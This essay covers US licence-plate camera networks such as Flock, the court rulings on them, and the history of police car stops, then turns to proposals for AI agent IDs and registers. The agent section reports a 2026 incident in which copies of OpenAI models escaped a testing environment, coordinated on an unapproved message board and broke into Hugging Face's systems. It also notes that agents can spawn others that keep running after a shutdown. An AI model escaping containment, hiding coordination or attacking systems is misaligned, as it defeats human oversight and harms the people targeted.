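Even a police chief may not know who can see the data. *Inside Virginia's city halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock surveillance protests* (Falayi, 2026) reports that a resident asked the police at the College of William & Mary how their Flock data were shared, and the chief had to ask the company. A Flock vice president sent him scripted answers that did not directly address the question and told him he could forward them unchanged.

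### What people search for

Flock had more than 100,000 cameras in the United States by November 2026, according to *What We Know*, a Pew Research Center article (Seets, 2026). Young Americans for Liberty, a group campaigning against the cameras, cites a Washington Post report that Flock claimed more than 120,000 cameras and about 20 billion scans a month. That would be roughly 5,500 scans a day for each camera.

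Police use the network to find stolen cars, missing people and vehicles that left the scene of a violent crime. Norfolk's police have had some success with all three. These uses have little to do with road safety. Most drivers would probably accept them, but other uses are much harder to defend.

In May 2025 a sheriff's office in Texas searched 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who, officers said, had given herself an abortion. The search included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal. Sheriff Adam King said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that his officers wanted to get her to a hospital (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). Police records that emerged later that year showed that deputies had also opened a death investigation over the fetus. Whatever its motive, one rural sheriff's office could search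 cameras that towns in other states had bought to deal with their own crime.

Some officers have searched plate-reader data for private reasons. Police in Florida arrested officer Christopher Goodson in August 2026. He had looked up his estranged wife's car more than 700 times in under two years, Fortune (2026) reported. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, describes numerous reported cases of officers using plate readers to stalk women. Search logs exposed such officers, but they also show that the system did little to stop them, since Goodson's searches went on from September 2024 to June 2026.

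Immigration enforcement has caused the most trouble for Flock. In August 2025 the Illinois secretary of state announced that an audit had found that Flock gave U.S. Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois camera data, in breach of a state law. According to a City of Berkeley (2026) document on surveillance technology, police in Mountain View, California, found that Flock had switched on a "nationwide" setting without telling them, which opened the city's data to federal agencies, including the Air Force.

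### The licence as an identity card

Americans now also show their driver licences to buy alcohol, open a bank account, board a plane and, in many states, vote. People who do not drive usually get an identity card from the motor vehicle department. In the REAL ID Act of 2005, Congress set standards for the licences that federal officials accept, including proof of lawful status in the country, and told states to give one another electronic access to their licence databases. Enforcement at airport checkpoints began in May 2025.

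Police also search licence photographs with face recognition software, which turns a face into a set of measurements and looks for the closest matches among stored faces. If officers have a picture of a thief from a shop's security camera, they can compare it with a state's licence photographs, which cover most of its adults. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that an FBI unit could search, or ask others to search, more than 641 million photographs, including passport and visa photographs and licence photographs from 21 states. The total counts pictures rather than people. The FBI got access to the licence photographs through agreements with state agencies, although drivers had posed for them so that an officer could check the card against the person holding it.

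Congress has restricted private individuals' use of licensing records far more than officials' use. In 1989 a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private investigator got her address from California's motor vehicle records. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 stopped states from releasing such records to most private enquirers, but it let any government agency use them to carry out its functions. Police across the country now exchange licence and registration records through a network called Nlets. A few states have set their own limits. New York passed a law in 2019 that generally stops its motor vehicle department from giving records to immigration enforcement agencies without a judge's order.

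### How a record gets new uses

Plates and licences gained these uses in much the same way. A state first required every driver to carry an identifier and kept a list linking it to a name and address. That step needed a law and sometimes a public fight. Once the record could be searched, officials could often add a new use with only a policy decision, such as an agreement between two agencies, a changed setting or another name on a hotlist. They did not have to ask drivers for anything more, so drivers had little reason to notice.

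Number plates existed for about a century before police could use them to track ordinary drivers, because someone had to read each number and write it down. Cheap cameras and storage made that work unnecessary.

They also changed the kind of choice an officer makes. In the formula for a driver's chance of being stopped, *o* was the chance that an officer sees the driver, and it stayed low because a patrolman can watch only one stretch of road at a time. A camera records every passing car, and an officer can decide weeks later whose movements to look up, without needing a traffic violation.

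### Why courts treated plates as public

Since the 1960s, judges have mostly decided whether something is a search by asking whether the police invaded an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. This test gave drivers little protection. In United States v. Knotts (1983), police hid a radio beeper in a drum of chemicals and used it to help follow a car to a drug laboratory. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone on the road could have watched the car go by.

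Three years later, in *New York v. Class*, the Court held that drivers cannot reasonably expect privacy in a vehicle identification number, which the law requires to be visible from outside the car. Lower courts have applied the same reasoning to number plates. Much like Burger's argument in *Carney*, this reasoning is circular, since the state orders drivers to display a number and judges then treat it as public because it is on display.

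United States v. Jones (2012) was the first serious setback for the idea that movements on public roads are never private. Police suspected Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner, of dealing cocaine. They attached a GPS tracker to the car he drove and recorded its position for 28 days. They had a warrant, but they attached the device a day after it expired and in Maryland, where it did not apply.

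All nine justices agreed that this was a search, but for different reasons. Scalia, writing for five, reasoned that a car is an "effect" under the Fourth Amendment and that the police had physically intruded on it to get information. That reasoning doesn't cover plate readers, which never touch the car. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the other four, objected to the length of the tracking. He argued that people had never expected police to record a car's every movement for weeks, because doing so had cost too much. Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion but shared Alito's concern, writing that such records can reveal trips to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic, a union meeting or a mosque.

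Five justices therefore thought that long-term tracking could be a search even if nobody touched the car. The Court adopted that view in Carpenter v. United States (2018), a case about phone location records. Alito had also suggested that legislatures might be better placed than judges to set limits on tracking.

### Norfolk, Tulsa and Alabama

Since *Jones*, the argument over plate readers has mostly been about how much they record. Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, two law-abiding drivers in Norfolk, sued the city over its cameras. In about four and a half months, the system had photographed Schmidt's car roughly 475 times and Arrington's roughly 325 times. Both were among the 5 per cent of drivers it photographed most often.

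In January 2026 a federal judge ruled for the city. Norfolk's cameras read each of the two plates two or three times a day on average, while police in *Carpenter* had an average of 101 location points a day for one man's phone. When a plate was read more than once in a day, the readings were typically miles apart and about 45 to 50 minutes apart. The judge contrasted this with Baltimore, where police had hired planes to film about 90 per cent of the city in daylight. A federal appeals court ruled against that programme in 2021. The judge accepted that plate readers could go too far, but found that Norfolk's had not yet done so.

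The comparison of numbers is fair, but it gives drivers little to rely on. The judge said no fixed number of readings would be too many, and he accepted that a camera at every street corner might change the answer. So the limit depends on how many cameras the city chooses to put up. He also noted that the police, when choosing sites, had considered how easily a criminal could avoid the cameras, which makes them hard for everyone else to avoid too.

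He let the two drivers challenge the photographing of their cars and the storage of the photos, but not police searches of the database, because no officer had looked them up outside the lawsuit. Innocent drivers will rarely learn that an officer has looked them up, so most challenges to searches will come from people whom police caught with something illegal, as happened with car searches after *Carroll*.

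In May 2026 Freddie Alaniz, a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, noticed the California plate on Melisa Kyle's car and searched Flock's national database. He found more than fifty sightings in several states over a month. He stopped her, questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. Accounts differ on what he had seen before he first searched the database. Smalley (2026) reports in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* that Kyle had changed lanes without signalling. According to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026), he typed "traffic violation" as a reason for the database search before he had witnessed one.

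On 1 October Judge Sara Hill threw out the evidence. She held that Alaniz had carried out an unconstitutional search by calling up Kyle's history without a warrant. She relied heavily on Chatrie v. United States, a June 2026 Supreme Court decision about phone location data held by Google. She did not accept that being visible on the road made the search constitutional, because people carry phones in public too.

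Her ruling protects drivers in a way that *Whren* did not. A traffic violation would have justified stopping Kyle whatever the deputy's motive, but it could not justify searching a month of her travel records. Other judges don't have to follow it, and most have decided the other way. The day after the ruling, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit against San Jose's network. In *Porter*, the appeals court had already held that a town's use of at most ten cameras was not a search. In *Commonwealth v. Church* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Virginia reversed a trial judge's decision that police needed a warrant to use Norfolk's system.

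In November 2026 Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning. He described a plate reading as a "snapshot" of a car at one moment, and said judges should not speculate about what Flock's cameras might do in future. That is a sound objection to some of Hill's language about drones hovering over a city. But the deputy in Tulsa already had fifty readings from one month, which reveal much more than a single reading. The Norfolk drivers have appealed to the court that ruled against Baltimore's planes. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, supports them, arguing that police can combine plate data with other records to work out whom they are watching.

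### Deleting the data and taking down the cameras

Legislatures can limit these networks without waiting for judges, most simply by requiring police to delete the data. New Hampshire requires them to purge most plate readings within three minutes. Officers there can still get an alert when a stolen car passes, but they cannot look up where an ordinary driver went last week. Virginia has a weaker rule, which since July 2025 has generally required police to delete readings after 21 days. Norfolk had kept them for 30. Norfolk also now shares its data only with other agencies in the state, so a search like the Texas sheriff's should no longer reach its cameras. But Virginia's rule does not cover readings that an officer has already downloaded.

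Flock itself announced in August 2026 that cities could block outside searches tied to immigration. The option is useful, but it depends on officers stating honestly why they are searching, and a company can reverse a policy more easily than a state can repeal a law.

Many cities have stopped using Flock. Los Angeles police dropped it in July 2026 (Curl, 2026, *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*). The council in Harrisonburg, Virginia, voted 4–0 to leave that month, and Monroe County, Indiana, agreed to pay $3,000 to have six cameras removed. In Renton, Washington, 24 cameras installed in 2024 were due to come down after the contract ended on 2 November (KIRO 7, 2026, *City of Renton ends Flock camera contract*).

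Counts of these departures vary. The highest comes from Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group, which counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026 alone (TechSpot, *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace*, 2026). Even that is about 4 per cent of the more than 5,000 communities where Flock operates. A driver whose town has removed its cameras can still pass cameras in the next town.

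After a city cancels its contract, Flock may keep some of the data and leave its cameras in place for a time. The Berkeley document warns that the city's agreement would let Flock keep anonymised data derived from the city's records permanently, and transfer the contract to any company that bought Flock. In *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*, Feder (2026) writes that Plymouth cancelled because Flock's cameras had wrongly flagged him. A month later the company still would not say when it would remove the equipment, so the police chief unplugged the cameras.

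## Disputes over how much the car explains

Plate readers spread because cameras became cheap, but also because states required plates, towns signed contracts and most judges declined to call a plate reading a search. Technology and choice also both shaped the older history of car stops and searches, and scholars disagree about how much each mattered. Seo makes stronger claims for the car's role in some places than in others. In a summary of her book, she calls mass car ownership a "technological shock" that transformed American policing. Replying to critics in Cato Unbound, she accepts that police harassed people who looked out of place before there were cars, but argues that cars changed what the practice led to. Seth Stoughton, a law professor and former police officer who found Seo's thesis convincing, noted that her account also includes Prohibition, the professionalisation of the police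 and the growth of criminal law.

It is easy to confuse three different claims about the car:

- Cars were sufficient. Any country that adopted them in large numbers would end up with police who could stop and search drivers more or less as they chose.
- Cars were necessary. Without them, American police would not have gained that freedom.
- Cars sped up and spread a change that was already under way.

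A single car-owning country that tightly limited its police would show that cars are not enough to widen police discretion. Showing that cars are not necessary would take a convincing account of how police could have gained the same powers without them.

### Stops on foot

Lars Trautman, then at the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues in Cato Unbound's *Reaching the Same Destination on Foot* that American police would have gained their discretion without cars, only more slowly. His main evidence is stop-and-frisk, the pedestrian stops and pat-downs that the Supreme Court approved in *Terry*. Courts have accepted "furtive movements", nervousness and even unusual calm as grounds for suspicion. Most pedestrians will eventually give an officer such a reason, just as most drivers will eventually break a rule. Trautman thinks pedestrians are worse off in one way, because police can stop them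 when they have done nothing illegal, whereas a traffic stop at least depends on a law that elected legislators passed.

Police in New York, where many people walk or take the subway, recorded about 685,000 street stops in 2011. Seo writes in The New York Review of Books that 54 per cent of the people they stopped in 2013 were Black and 12 per cent were white. That year, a federal judge held the city liable for an unconstitutional policy.

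Seo answers Trautman partly by arguing that traffic gave cities more police, who then did more police work of every kind. In Los Angeles between 1902 and 1912, the number of patrolmen per resident rose by a third, traffic arrests rose more than twentyfold, and arrests for begging, drunkenness, vagrancy and disturbing the peace rose by 45 per cent. The department reported in 1912 that its traffic squad nearly paid for itself in fines and also "assisted in the general work of the Police Department".

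The arrest figures support Seo's argument less than they seem to. The city's population roughly tripled between 1902 and 1912, so if the 45 per cent refers to the number of arrests, which Seo does not make clear, police were arresting far fewer drunks and vagrants per resident at the end of the decade. The dates are also early for cars to be the cause, since Seo places the start of mass production around 1910. The department's remark about its traffic squad is better evidence, because it describes traffic officers doing other police work almost from the beginning.

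Seo also has a legal answer. Frisking someone without grounds for an arrest used to be illegal, but judges and law professors largely ignored the practice until police began doing it to respectable people. In the 1930s and 1940s reformers tried to legalise it. One of their proposals, the Uniform Arrest Act of 1942, let officers hold a suspicious person for up to two hours. Chief Justice Earl Warren's opinion for the Court in *Terry* cited both the reformers and *Carroll*. Seo thinks stop-and-frisk would have stayed "under the radar" if police had left respectable people alone.

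Warren did cite *Carroll*, but he took the main step of his argument from *Camara*, a housing inspection case in which the Court had weighed the public's need for a search against the intrusion on the individual. The Court could have used the same reasoning to decide *Terry* without any cases about cars. Seo's imagined history also partly supports Trautman, because police who frisk people illegally, with nobody objecting, have almost as much freedom as police who do it lawfully.

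### Older controls on movement

Historians of Black travel start the story much earlier. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Driving While Black*, the historian Gretchen Sorin traces limits on Black Americans' movement from the slave ships to the segregated South. In the slave states, patrols stopped Black people on the roads and demanded to see a pass signed by an owner, much as police would later demand a licence. City police also had wide discretion, and a book excerpt on the history website Bunk describes how they decided which speakers, marchers and pickets to allow.

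Another piece on Bunk, a review of Seo's book, uses this history to dispute her argument. Prosperous white drivers had to deal with traffic officers but never became targets of criminal investigation. On this view, cars strengthened an old racial pattern more than they created a new kind of policing.

A story from Candacy Taylor's *Overground Railroad* (2020), which Seo retells in The New York Review of Books, fits that view because it shows a policeman enforcing a racial order much older than the traffic code. In the 1950s a Southern policeman stopped the family of Taylor's stepfather, Ron, and demanded to know who owned their good car. Ron's father said that it belonged to his employer and that his wife was the employer's maid. The officer asked, "Where's your hat?" Ron's father pointed to a chauffeur's cap in the back, a prop he carried for such stops, and the officer let them go.

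Seo replies that Sorin and Taylor miss the legal change that cars caused. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 opened motels and restaurants to Black travellers, and most owners eventually obeyed. The act did not limit officers' freedom to choose which cars to stop.

The end of the old vagrancy laws helps to reconcile the two accounts. After *Papachristou*, police could no longer count on a vague charge like "prowling by auto", but a rule on broken tail lights was clear enough that it could hold up in court. The traffic code therefore gave police a new legal basis for stops, many of which had an old motive, and it applied to far more people than the vagrancy laws had.

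### Whiskey and drugs

Wesley Oliver, a law professor at Duquesne University, traces much of modern search law to Prohibition. In JURIST's *Prohibition’s Legacy* (2020), he writes that liquor searches caused such outrage in the 1920s that courts in about half the states began to exclude illegally obtained evidence. The Supreme Court imposed that rule on every state in Mapp v. Ohio (1961). As a result, officers have much more detailed guidance on when to search a car boot than on when to shoot.

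Oliver mainly explains why judges restrained searches, while Seo explains why they allowed so many, so both accounts can be right. Del Bianco's *How Prohibition Rewrote the Fourth Amendment* more directly challenges the car's importance. He surveyed court decisions, briefs and legal commentary from the period and found that many federal judges reinterpreted the Fourth Amendment to suit the Eighteenth, which had banned alcohol. They protected the home strongly and gave weaker protection to everything outside it. If he is right, the car mattered in *Carroll* mostly because it was outside the home and carrying liquor.

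Several states banned alcohol in the 1850s, before there were cars, which allows a rough comparison with Prohibition in the 1920s. Enforcement of the earlier bans quickly broke down. *How Law Shapes Policing* attributes this to legal restraints, including the protection of private homes, distrust of accomplices' testimony and rules on officers' liability. In the 1920s, when there were cars, Prohibition changed the law instead. But cars were not the only difference between the two periods. In a summary of Oliver's earlier work, Jotwell describes how new professional police forces gained political power and eventually won the right to arrest without warrants and to get search warrants on hearsay. *The Modern History of Probable Cause* (Oliver 2011) dates the modern meaning of "probable cause" to the mid-nineteenth century, so the standard that Taft applied in 1925 was newer than his appeal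 to the Congress of 1789 suggested.

The timing suggests that several causes combined. In a review of Seo's book in *Technology and Culture*, the historian of technology Peter Norton notes that mass car ownership, deadly roads and Prohibition came together in the 1920s. Prohibition explains why the leading case concerned whiskey, but not why the power outlasted Prohibition. Traffic codes were about sixty years old when the federal government began teaching police to use traffic stops for drug searches, so the codes alone cannot explain why the practice became systematic in the 1980s. Seo accepts this, writing that the drug war "institutionalized" pretext stops. But police were already using stops to look for other crimes, as Eugene Weiner had found in 1964. Seo also cites James Forman's *Locking Up Our Own* (2017), which describes Black mayors, judges and police chiefs who supported pretext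 stops because crime was hurting their own neighbourhoods.

### Minor offences and lenient judges

John Pfaff, a law professor at Fordham University, estimates in his response to Seo in Cato Unbound that American police make 10 or 11 million arrests a year, only about 1.8 million of them for serious violence or serious property crime. Scholars often explain the large number of petty offences by a wish to punish poor and Black people, but Pfaff points out that legislators also used criminal law against early drivers, who were mostly white and well-off. In Georgia every traffic violation is still a misdemeanour that can carry jail time. He concludes that the instinct to punish runs deeper than prejudice. Seo answers that the instinct to punish respectable people took time to develop. Officials first appealed to drivers' honour and good sense, and turned to criminal penalties when that failed.

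Classifying fewer offenses as crimes would not by itself have stopped pretext stops, since police could stop the car in *Whren* for a civil violation. Who enforces the rule matters more. Trautman observes that a health inspector who finds a body in a restaurant does not take over the murder investigation, whereas a traffic officer can investigate whatever he comes across. Trautman attributes this to the car's mobility. But Vollmer's proposal for a separate traffic agency suggests that towns could have kept traffic enforcement apart from criminal investigation if they had been willing to pay for it.

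Clark Neily of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts more blame on judges. He imagines a candid officer who testifies that he followed a young Black man in an expensive car, waited for him to miss a signal and stopped him because of his race. Under *Whren*, the stop would still be reasonable for Fourth Amendment purposes. Neily sees this as part of judges' general habit of deferring to government, which extends far beyond policing.

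Trautman dislikes pretext stops but defends the ruling. He argues that the justices were deferring to the legislators who wrote the traffic code, and that every trial judge would have to do statistical analysis to detect pretext from a department's past stops. Seo suspects the justices were also thinking of other laws. If traffic enforcement became suspect because everyone speeds, a polluter might soon make the same argument about the Clean Water Act. She replies that traffic stops are different because of their racial pattern.

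Judicial deference and the car together widen police discretion, because few laws give an officer as many violations to choose from during a shift as traffic law does.

Motorists could also fight back when they cared to. Norton notes that Seo leaves out the American Automobile Association, which marked speed traps on its road maps and often embarrassed towns into changing their practices. Truckers warned one another by radio. Authorities kept winning court cases about searches, but they often lost the fight over strict speed limits.

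### Highways and suburbs

The sociologist Spencer Headworth explains in *Rules of the Road* (2023) why Americans could not easily escape traffic police by leaving the car at home. Governments built highways and suburbs around the car, until more than 85 per cent of working Americans commuted by car. Officials ran many of the new roads through minority neighbourhoods and displaced hundreds of thousands of people, while housing discrimination kept many of them out of the suburbs. Headworth also traces the car's effects on other parts of criminal justice. Two-way radios let headquarters direct patrol cars, crimes that crossed state lines drew in the federal government, and courts suspended licences over unpaid fines.

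This wider account adds a useful link to Seo's, because much of the country's dependence on cars resulted from policy. It is harder to test, since cars affected almost everything in twentieth-century America. Fenster (2024), in *Spencer Headworth, Rules of the Road*, criticises the book for relying heavily on other scholars and for saying little about lower courts or how police departments understood the rules. Prifogle, in *Review of Policing the Open Road*, would like more local evidence from Seo as well, and points out that cars and modern policing arrived alongside urbanisation. Cities need more police than villages do, with or without cars, and a national history cannot easily separate the effects of cars from those of urbanisation.

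### Britain, Canada and Germany

Other countries provide a better check, because they adopted the same machine under different laws.

Britain introduced number plates and driving licences with the Motor Car Act 1903. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a uniformed officer there may stop any driver without suspicion. In England and Wales, police need only reasonable suspicion of stolen goods, drugs or a weapon, not probable cause, to search a person or a car in public without a warrant. British officers must explain their grounds for a search and normally make a record, but the law gives them more freedom at the roadside than American officers have.

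Much of that freedom is older than the car. The Metropolitan Police Act 1839 let London constables stop and search any cart, carriage or person they reasonably suspected of carrying stolen goods. The worst disputes have concerned pedestrians. In April 1981 plainclothes officers in Brixton, in south London, stopped 943 people within a few days, more than half of them Black, and riots followed. In recent years police in England and Wales have searched Black people at roughly four times the rate of white people. Trautman imagined something close to this for the United States.

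Canadian police still have the random-stop power at issue in *Luamba*, but their search rules are stricter than American ones. In *R. v. Grant* (1993), the Canadian Supreme Court refused to create a general exception for vehicles, so police who search a car without a warrant usually have to show that getting one was impracticable. That is close to the rule Taft announced in 1925 and later American judges abandoned. Canadian police can also search a car after a lawful arrest if the search is connected to the offence, and Ontario lets them search for unlawfully carried alcohol or cannabis without a warrant.

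German police may also stop any driver for a traffic check. To search a car for evidence of a crime, they generally need a judge's order unless delay would put the evidence at risk. State laws on preventing danger give them wider powers. In 2017 the Federal Court of Justice accepted a pretext stop much like the American "whisper" stop. Drug investigators in Hesse had asked traffic police to pull over a suspect, and the court allowed the evidence because a judge would have approved the search on the facts the investigators already had. German judges have been stricter about plate readers. In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court held that an automatic plate check intrudes on a driver's rights even when it finds no match and the system deletes the plate at once.

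| Country | Can police stop a driver who shows no sign of an offence? | Can they search the boot without a warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No, except at roadblocks | Yes, with probable cause |
| England and Wales | Yes | Yes, with reasonable suspicion |
| Canada | Yes, under a 1990 ruling now being challenged | Usually only if a warrant is impracticable, or after an arrest |
| Germany | Yes | In urgent cases, or under state laws on preventing danger |

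Written powers do not show how often police use them, and four countries are a small sample. All four gave police some way to stop drivers who had done nothing wrong. This is unsurprising, since an officer cannot check a licence or smell a driver's breath while the car is moving. The countries differ much more on what an officer may do after the stop. Those rules were choices by lawmakers and judges that the car did not make necessary.

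### Weighing the three claims

Cars alone do not explain American police search powers. Canada and Germany each have tens of millions of vehicles, but neither adopted the American rule that probable cause alone justifies opening the boot. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that a country full of cars will probably let its police stop drivers easily.

Whether cars were necessary for wide police discretion is harder to settle, because we can't observe American history without them. London's law of 1839, American vagrancy arrests and New York's street stops all suggest that police could have gained wide discretion over poor and minority pedestrians anyway. Seo's argument is strongest for office workers, because without cars police would have been much less likely to gain a lawful reason to stop almost any of them on the way home.

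The evidence best supports the claim that cars sped up and spread a change already under way. They brought the middle class under regular police supervision and gave officers almost endless valid reasons for a stop. American legislators, police chiefs and judges then decided how much officers could do once they had a reason, and at several points they could have chosen differently. Seo's own remedy would also change policy rather than take away cars. Harvard Gazette's *Legal historian traces ‘racism on the road’* (2021) reports that, in a 2021 talk at Harvard, she called for taking traffic enforcement away from the police.

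## Identity codes and registers for AI agents, 2024–2026

New York made owners put their initials on the backs of their cars in 1901, when few people had a car. Governments are now considering something similar for AI agents. In most countries an agent can still open a website, fill in a form and place an order without showing whose it is, and the website's owner may not know that a program did it. Several proposals would change this with an agent ID, which lets others trace an agent to its principal, and an agent register, a database that links agents to their principals.

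### Why identify agents?

One reason is that agents are multiplying. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in July 2026 that more than half of internet traffic no longer came from people, and that requests from AI agents had risen by over 1,700 per cent (cited in Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026). Search engines and other simple programs produced much of the web's traffic long before there were AI agents, so the first figure is less dramatic than it sounds. But people seem ready to use agents for ordinary errands. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm BCG, 42 per cent of consumers said they would let AI do all their shopping in at least one category of goods.

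Researchers were making the case for agent IDs when agents still failed at simple tasks. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that governing agents requires knowing who uses them, where, why and how. Some of the harms they had in mind are hard to notice. Suppose a company uses an agent long term to read job applications, interview applicants, choose whom to hire and later assess their work. If the agent is biased against some applicants, the company may take years to find out, and the worst effects may appear only when someone compares many companies that use such agents.

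Agents can also start other agents to do parts of a job. Stopping the first one may leave the others running, and Chan and colleagues noted that there was no way to tell when an agent had created another.

The evidence about what an agent did is also scattered. The company that runs an agent for its users can usually see everything it does, while an airline or a bank sees only the requests that reach its own website. Chan and colleagues therefore assessed three measures: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring, and activity logs kept for later study. Before any of these were adopted, they wanted more work on how the measures would affect privacy and the power of the companies and agencies that held the information.

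Two years later a large accident made the subject urgent. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were copies of its own advanced models and had escaped from a testing environment that should have been isolated. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of a follow-up investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, more than 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them carried out the attack.

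Hadfield and colleagues point out that these agents were eventually traced to OpenAI, but they expect later cases to be harder to trace. A criminal might hide his connection to an agent, or an AI system with no principal might run itself on servers that nobody watches closely, leaving victims with nobody to sue.

That is a reasonable worry, but the breach is weak evidence for agent IDs. The agents got in through security holes, and software that does this doesn't need to show an identifier. IDs could help indirectly if enough businesses refused to deal with agents that lacked them, because a runaway agent would then struggle to rent computers or open an account. Hadfield and colleagues suggest asking agents for ID and further information at points like these, including when an agent orders the synthesis of biological materials.

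### The design of August 2026

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) separates two functions that a number plate combines. An identifier lets a website recognise an agent and look up facts about it, while "identity binding" ties the agent to a person or company that the law can hold responsible. A forum needs only the identifier to ban a badly behaved agent, but a bank that has lost money needs identity binding.

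The design that Gillian Hadfield and colleagues published on 27 August 2026 keeps the two functions apart for as long as possible. It came out of a two-day workshop that Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, held with the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation directed by Dan Hendrycks. The 25 participants came from universities, AI companies, industry, standards bodies and regulators. They wanted stricter requirements for riskier actions, just as a person needs identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They also had to allow for the fact that, unlike with people, an operator can copy an agent, split it into versions or merge it with another, and an agent may exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. The system would therefore have to record which agent came from which, and what each had permission to do.

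First, a register run by a third party has to tie the agent to a principal, which may be a person or a company. The register then issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier", a code that stands for the principal without giving a name. Hadfield and colleagues compare it to a license plate, which means little by itself but lets others trace the owner through a register.

The comparison undersells the design. In the login standards that use the term, "pairwise" means that each website gets a different code for the same user. A common way to produce one is

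code = *H*(website, account, secret)

where *H* is a hash function, a calculation that always turns the same input into the same output but is practically impossible to run backwards, and the secret is a value that only the issuer knows. An agent might be 7F3K at a pharmacy and Q92M at a bookshop. The pharmacy can recognise a returning customer, but the two shops cannot tell from the codes that they share one. A number plate is the same on every street, which is why a network of plate readers can follow a car.

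The register's operator can still connect the codes, because it can find the person behind 7F3K and work out which code that person's agent would have at any website.

The next part is the agent profile, a file on the agent kept in a register. It would name the agent's provider, underlying model and principal, list the tests the model has been through, and state what the agent may do and who approved it. It could also include fields for a particular trade and a short description of the agent's goal.

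A business that deals with the agent decides how much to check. It can ignore identity, confirm that the code exists, or ask for particular parts of the profile, which the agent can refuse to share. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that a neutral third party hold sensitive material in escrow, such as the principal's name and its link to the code. The third party would release some or all of it only through due process of law, after an agent had caused harm.

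The article doesn't settle when a registry should reveal the person behind an agent. In one passage, anyone dealing with an agent can trace it to a person by "sending requests to the registry as necessary". In another, escrow "could" withhold the person's name until a legal process requires its release. A shop with a complaint might get a customer's name by asking under the first rule, but would have to persuade someone outside the dispute under the second.

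Hadfield and colleagues also say the system has the advantage of needing no new law or government body, because industry could build it from existing and proposed standards. That would be faster. But they also want clear rules on who may use the data, and without a law those rules would have to come from the register's terms of service, which a company can change at any time.

### One purchase

Suppose Dana, who has diabetes, tells her agent to buy a $60 blood-sugar monitor from an online pharmacy. She has registered the agent with permission to spend up to $100 at a time. The agent opens the pharmacy's website and gives its code, 7F3K. The pharmacy checks the register to confirm that the code exists and covers a $60 purchase, then takes the order. Some weeks later, the pharmacy finds eleven refund claims under 7F3K for parcels that arrived safely and calls the police.

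| | During the purchase | After the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | The code, the item, the price, the time and the agent's permission to spend $60, plus whatever the payment and delivery details reveal | Everything 7F3K has done at this pharmacy |
| Register's operator | Dana's name, the agent's profile and the fact that this pharmacy checked the code at this moment, but not what the agent bought | That the police are asking about 7F3K |
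| Police | Nothing | The order history from the pharmacy and, through legal process, Dana's name from the register or the escrow holder |

The code gives Dana little privacy in this case, since the pharmacy needs an address for the parcel and probably has her name from the card. It would protect her better when her agent only reads, compares prices or posts a question, because those tasks don't otherwise have to reveal who she is.

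Each time someone checks Dana's agent against the register, the register's operator learns where the agent was and when. After a year, the operator could hold a list that includes a clinic, a debt adviser and a trade union. Engineers can avoid this by having the operator sign a digital certificate in advance, which the agent carries and the pharmacy can verify without contacting anybody. But the pharmacy won't know if the operator cancelled the agent an hour ago, so the certificates have to expire quickly.

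Businesses could also undo the design by asking for too much information. If the pharmacy's insurer prefers named customers, the pharmacy can demand the principal's name for every order, and Dana must agree or shop elsewhere. If most shops do the same, the pseudonym will hide very little. Shops and banks came to ask for driver licences in much the same way. People who don't use agents would be affected too, because a website that treats agents differently has to find out which visitors are human. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that people may have to prove they are not agents.

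Finally, the register may not name Dana. The principal is a legal person, which can be a company, and some governments want to create a type of company that agents run. President Javier Milei has sent Argentina's Congress a bill for companies owned by humans and operated only by agents, and a proposal in Delaware would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company". Hadfield and colleagues warn that people could use legal personhood for agents to escape liability. Police who traced a code to such a company would still have to find out who was behind it.

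### Estonia's agent code

Estonia has gone further than most countries towards an official register of agents. Every resident already has an eleven-digit personal code, and banks, pharmacies, schools and state offices file their records under it. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan for AI to act for people and organisations within set limits that others could verify and audit. He said in the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* that it must be clear "who is acting on whose behalf with what rights".

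Estonia's plan for AI agents extends a system that Estonians already use to act for one another, according to *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), a personal essay by a former chief information officer of the Estonian government. Ilves calls Bloomberg's headline that Estonia would grant "AI bots legal rights" a misunderstanding. Under the existing system, an accountant files a client's taxes under her own identity, with powers the client has granted. The tax office therefore knows that she is not the client, what she may do and when her authority ends. Ilves counted more than 191 separate permissions he could grant for tax and customs reports alone. When a program does the same work through the client's own login, the tax office cannot tell it from the client.

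In the version Ilves described in August, a person would get a second code in the same format as their personal code, probably beginning with 9, and a separate register would link it to them. The code would cover all of the person's machines, because someone might run dozens of agents and replace them constantly. It would identify the person the agents acted for but not which program had acted, just as a number plate doesn't show who was driving.

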